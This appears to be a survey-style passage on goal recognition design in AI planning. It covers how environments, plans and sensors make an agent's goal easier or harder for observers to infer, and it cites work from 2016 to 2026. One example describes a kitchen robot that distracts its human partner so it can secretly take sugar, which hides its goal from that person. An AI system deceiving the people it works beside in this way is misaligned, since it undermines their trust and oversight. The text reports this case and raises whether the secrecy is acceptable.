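Whoever controls an environment can change it to expose an agent's goal or to hide it. In *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024) redesign the same grid for each purpose. The grid is laid out like the airport hall, but the agent is a robot and its possible goals are the two far corners. The robot takes a shortest route, and the observer sees every move. The designer may remove actions, such as the move from one square to the next, as long as both goals stay reachable.

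To make goals transparent, the designer removes one action, the first step straight ahead. Like the barrier in the airport, this lowers the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) from 4 to 0. To make goals private, the designer removes four actions, which forces the robot to walk four steps straight ahead before it turns. For example, the designer can remove the last step onto the far row from every square outside the middle column, so that a robot that turned early would need a detour to reach either corner. Each goal still takes six steps, but only one of its fifteen shortest routes is left.

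### Why a high wcd does not guarantee privacy

Pozanco and colleagues introduce a measure of privacy called worst-case non-distinctiveness (wcnd), the number of opening steps during which no legal behaviour can reveal the goal. In the original grid, wcnd is 0 because a robot reveals its goal if its first step is to the left. After the four removals, it is 4. Their printed formula would give 1 and 5 because it returns the length of the shortest path that reveals the goal, but the values they report leave out the revealing step.

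The original grid already has a wcd of 4, and removing actions can raise it only by making a goal take more than six steps to reach. A designer who wanted to maximise wcd without lengthening the journey would therefore leave the grid alone, even though a robot could still reveal its goal with its first step. The wcd describes the most private path, so it suits an agent that can calculate and follow that path. People who don't know anyone is watching won't plan around the observer, so they need a high wcnd. If a traveller picks a shortest route at random, their goal stays ambiguous for an average of 1.3 steps in the original grid and exactly four in the private one.

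The two measures also differ when there are more than two goals. The wcd is high if even one pair of goals shares a long path. The wcnd is the lowest value for any pair, so every legal path fits every goal until it reaches that length.

To find good redesigns, Pozanco and colleagues first compute the optimal plans for all the goals, then try removing actions that appear in those plans, starting with single actions. They tested this on 300 environments from five planning domains, with three to five goals each and a limit of 15 minutes. The table shows the average values before and after redesign.

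| Domain | wcd, redesigned for transparency | wcnd, redesigned for privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 5.2 → 3.7 | 2.4 → 4.4 |
| Depots | 5.0 → 4.0 | 0 → 4.0 |
| Grid | 4.2 → 1.8 | 0 → 1.4 |
| IPC-Grid (a second grid domain) | 11.1 → 8.5 | 2.0 → 3.0 |
| Logistics | – | 0 → 10.0 |

These averages look better than the overall result because they cover only the problems that the software improved, about 16% of the total for the transparency and privacy measures. Even when redesigning a plain grid succeeded, it guaranteed little more than one private step. For transparency, the software was 43 to 109 times as fast as Keren, Gal and Karpas's latest-split method, and on the plain grid it also reached a lower wcd.

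This work provides the redesign tool that the 2016 IJCAI paper lacked, but only for an observer who sees everything. The experiments did not change the sensors, which the 2016 agent relies on.

### How many goals should stay possible?

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, object that the 2016 method hides only part of a plan. The method finds the alternative goal that shares the longest ambiguous path with the true one, but the agent's first action after that path may reveal the true goal. They instead propose a k-ambiguous plan, which achieves the true goal and leaves the observer with at least k possible goals, including the true one.

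In Kulkarni and colleagues' work, the observer keeps a belief, the set of all states that fit the observations so far. A plan is k-ambiguous if at least k of the goals are each satisfied by some state in the final belief. They check this only at the end because the observer receives the whole record after the agent has finished. The condition still protects the plan throughout, since any alternative plan that explains the full record also explains each earlier part of it.

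In one example from Keren, Gal and Karpas, four blocks stand in a stack, with B on C, C on A and A on D. The agent wants A on B, and the decoy goals are B on C and D on C. The observer can tell whether the gripper is picking up or putting down a block, and whether at the table or on another block, but not which block it holds. The shortest plan takes six actions. To keep all three goals possible from the observer's view, the planner puts A on B and then moves C and D around for another six actions, which doubles the plan's length.

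Those extra actions hide the goal because this observer accepts any plan that fits the record, however wasteful. The observer in the 2016 paper expects the agent to stay within a fixed margin of the optimal plan, and would count a twelve-action plan as legal only if that margin were at least six. The two methods therefore protect against different observers. An observer who expects efficient behaviour could also find the pointless shuffling suspicious.

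Keren, Gal and Karpas could also reply that a goal often can't stay hidden to the end. An airport traveller finishes at a gate, and if the observer can see the gate, no route will conceal the choice. In *Explicability?*, a survey of the field, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) accept that an agent can usually hide only the opening part of its plan. But where the sensors are poor enough, the 2016 measure covers a whole plan, as with the truck driver who hides all eight actions.

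The objection is stronger when there are many goals. The 2016 method needs only one alternative goal to remain possible, so Chakraborti and colleagues treat it as the special case k = 2. Suppose there are ten equally likely goals and the agent's path rules out eight of them. The path still counts as non-distinctive, but the observer can guess the goal correctly half the time. With a 5-ambiguous plan and no other clues, the observer's chance of guessing correctly would be at most one in five.

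Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether any plan meets this stricter guarantee is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. They tested their planner with k = 5 on 35 small problems, the largest of which had 96 possible actions. Average times by domain ranged from 32 to 56 seconds.

### What if the observer reruns the planner?

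Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the observer has no access to the agent's planner. Chakraborti and colleagues drop that assumption. An observer with a copy of the planner can run it once for each candidate goal and compare the results with what the sensors recorded. If only one goal produces a match, it is the agent's true goal. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore call a planner secure only if it produces the same observations whichever of the goals it is given.

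Suppose a building has three destinations, A, B and C. Routes to A and B share four steps along a north corridor, and routes to B and C share five steps along a south corridor. The 2016 method sends an agent bound for A along the north corridor, where its path also fits B. But it sends an agent bound for B along the south corridor, because that path stays ambiguous one step longer. An observer who reruns the method will therefore know that anyone in the north corridor is going to A.

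The 2016 paper doesn't guarantee privacy against an observer who can rerun the agent's planning method. It assumes the observer knows which plans are legal but not how the agent chooses among them. In some environments, the method still hides the goal from an observer who can rerun it. In the fully observed airport, for example, it has travellers bound for either gate walk four steps straight ahead, so rerunning it doesn't reveal their goal until the fifth step.

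The building with two corridors has no such easy solution. If agents bound for B always took the north corridor, anyone in the south corridor would have to be going to C. If they tossed a coin instead, and all three destinations were equally likely, an observer who saw someone in the north corridor would put the chance of A at two in three, which is better for the agent than certainty. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest something similar, adding random noise to the estimates that guide the planner's search. This weakens the attack but does not make the observations independent of the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues propose a change that would make them independent, in which the agent first uses the decoy goals to settle on a sequence of observations, then looks for a plan to its own goal that produces that sequence.

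### Teammates and monitored people

Whether a goal should be visible depends on what the observer will do with it. A robot helping a person assemble furniture can fetch the right tools only if it knows early what the person is building. The person also needs to know what the robot is building. In an example from Kulkarni and colleagues, a robot can build either a chair or a table. Both have legs, so the robot makes its task clear sooner if it starts with the seat or the back. Keren and colleagues point out in their 2020 survey that a low wcd helps such teams because it limits how long a partner must watch before knowing the goal. The agent then has less need to explain itself or take less efficient actions to match its partner's expectations.

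Observers can also use the same kind of information against people. Kulkarni and colleagues mention an attack in which an eavesdropper works out a password from the timing of someone's keystrokes. They programmed a kitchen robot that can either reveal or hide its goal. When the robot wants its human partner to know that it is adding sugar, it asks for the labelled sugar container. When it wants to protect a secret recipe, it asks the person to stir and, while they are distracted, takes sugar from an unlabelled container. In the second case the robot hides its goal from the person working beside it, so whether the method is acceptable depends on the reason for secrecy.

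The same person will often want some goals visible and others hidden. Someone with impaired sight may want a smart home to recognise when they are approaching a hot oven, but not to infer everything else they do. A measure that only counts possible goals doesn't capture this difference, because it gives every goal equal weight. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest replacing the count with a function that reflects how much each goal matters to the observer. This would let a designer make the dangerous goal easy to recognise and leave the others ambiguous.

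Keren's later work has mostly been on making goals easier to recognize. In 2020 she worked with Kulkarni and others on environments in which people can interpret a robot's behaviour more easily. *Information Shaping for Enhanced Goal Recognition of Partially-Informed Agents* (Keren, Xu and colleagues, 2020) studies agents who do not know their surroundings well. The observer knows the whole map and may tell the agent true facts about it before the agent sets out. This knowledge changes the agent's route, and the new route may reveal its goal sooner.

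Their example is a grid with hidden dangers and two goals. An agent bound for the first goal starts by moving up, and an agent bound for the second may move up or right, so the wcd is 4. If the observer reveals that a certain square on the right-hand route is safe, agents bound for the second goal will prefer to go right, so the first step reveals the goal and the wcd is 0. But if the observer also reveals a safe square on the other route, agents with either goal may again start by moving up, and the ambiguity returns. Telling the agent everything also gives a wcd of 4. Refining the observer's sensors can never raise the wcd, but informing the agent can, so a designer has to choose carefully which facts to share.

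Most of these results come from calculations about ideal agents. Keren also worked with Kasumba and colleagues on an experiment with people, reported in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*. They trained a model to predict an environment's wcd for a given style of behaviour, and used it to choose changes to the environment. People's goals were easier to recognise in the redesigned environments. The experiment was about exposing goals, so it does not show whether people could follow a privacy-preserving path or whether such a path would fool a human observer.

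### One plan for a friend and an enemy

An agent may have a teammate and an opponent watching at the same time. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) show that one plan can reveal the agent's goal to the teammate while leaving the opponent unsure of it, if the two have different sensors.

In an example from Keren, Gal and Karpas, two packages are at factory A and two are at factory B, and a truck must deliver two of the four, so there are six possible pairs. A friendly observer can read barcodes that identify the factory but not the package, and a hostile observer cannot tell the packages apart at all. If the truck loads one package from each factory, the friendly observer is left with four possible pairs. If it loads both packages from A, the friendly observer knows exactly which pair it has, while the hostile observer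 still has to consider all six.

Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by the difference between the number of goals left to the enemy, |Gₓ|, and to the friend, |G_C|, where n is the number of candidate goals:

GD = (|Gₓ| − |G_C|) / (n − 1).

The score is 1 when the truck loads both packages from A and 0.4 when it loads one from each factory. The truck can score 1 only because it may choose which packages to deliver. If its orders required one from each factory, it could not give its friend any more information with these sensors.

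In three standard planning domains with five goals per problem, the search method of Kulkarni and colleagues achieved average scores of 0.24 to 0.36. The enemy was left with only about one or one and a half more possible goals than the friend. The conditions were favourable, because the agent knew both sensor models exactly and the researchers had given the friend better sensors. If both observers had the same sensors and prior knowledge, no plan could leave them with different sets of possible goals.

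### Agents and observers that respond to each other

All these methods treat a goal as either possible or impossible. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, represent the observer's beliefs as probabilities instead. Their agent knows what the observer sees, works out how each observation will change the observer's beliefs, and receives rewards that depend on those beliefs. It can therefore consider how likely a goal seems to the observer, which wcd does not measure.

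Lepers and colleagues tested this in a maze with three possible goals, where the observer could see only one row of squares. An agent that wanted to reveal the left-hand goal went to the leftmost visible square and returned to it several times before moving on. It scored −3.59 on a measure that combines clarity with a penalty for walking, compared with −4.12 for an agent that took the shortest route. In another maze, where the sensors missed the agent half the time, it chose a longer route with more visible squares. The researchers concentrate on agents that want to be understood. Since the reward can be any function of the observer's beliefs, the same framework could reward an agent for keeping the observer uncertain, but they don't test this in their main experiments.

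The observers so far have all stayed in place, but in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025) let the observer move around a grid to get a better view. It can see only a small area in front of it, and has to decide which of three goals another agent is heading for. If it is watching a square on the way to one goal and nobody comes past, it treats that goal as less likely.

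Observers that moved at random and ignored such empty readings identified the goal in 12% to 28% of trials, depending on the grid's size and their starting distance from the agent. Observers that tracked where the agent might be and always headed for its most likely position succeeded in 60% to 82%. This is a problem for an agent that uses the 2016 method, because the privacy of its path depends on how accurately it models the sensors, and a blind spot may be gone by the time the agent reaches it. However, the agents that Zhang and colleagues studied didn't know they were being watched and didn't try to hide, so the results don't show how well a moving observer would do against an agent that does.

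Hiding a goal also involves a trade-off, which is easy to see on a grid. In the airport, a traveller with an even budget for detours gains one step of ambiguity for each extra step. The trade-off is harder to calculate for a vehicle or robot that moves continuously and has to correct its course constantly. Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2026), in *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation*, start from the fact that a good controller steers a machine steadily back towards its intended path. This makes the machine reliable, but it also helps an observer work out where it is going.

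Their observer maintains a large set of weighted guesses about the location and size of the target area and the planned time of arrival, and updates the weights with each new sighting. The agent tries to keep the observer's estimate at least a certain distance from the truth, with high probability. If the whole period has H updates and the agent accepts a total risk of ε, it is enough to keep the risk at each update below

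δ = 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/H).

For a 95% chance of staying private through 20 updates, the risk at each one must be no more than about 0.26%.

To meet this limit, the agent blends a control signal that follows the intended path with one that misleads the observer. Wang and colleagues find that the agent can satisfy both requirements if it may stray far enough from the path. If the limit is tight, the requirements may conflict, but Wang and colleagues have not proved that hiding then becomes impossible. Their analysis uses a very simple model of motion, in which the agent directly controls its velocity apart from a bounded disturbance, and assumes that the observer only watches.
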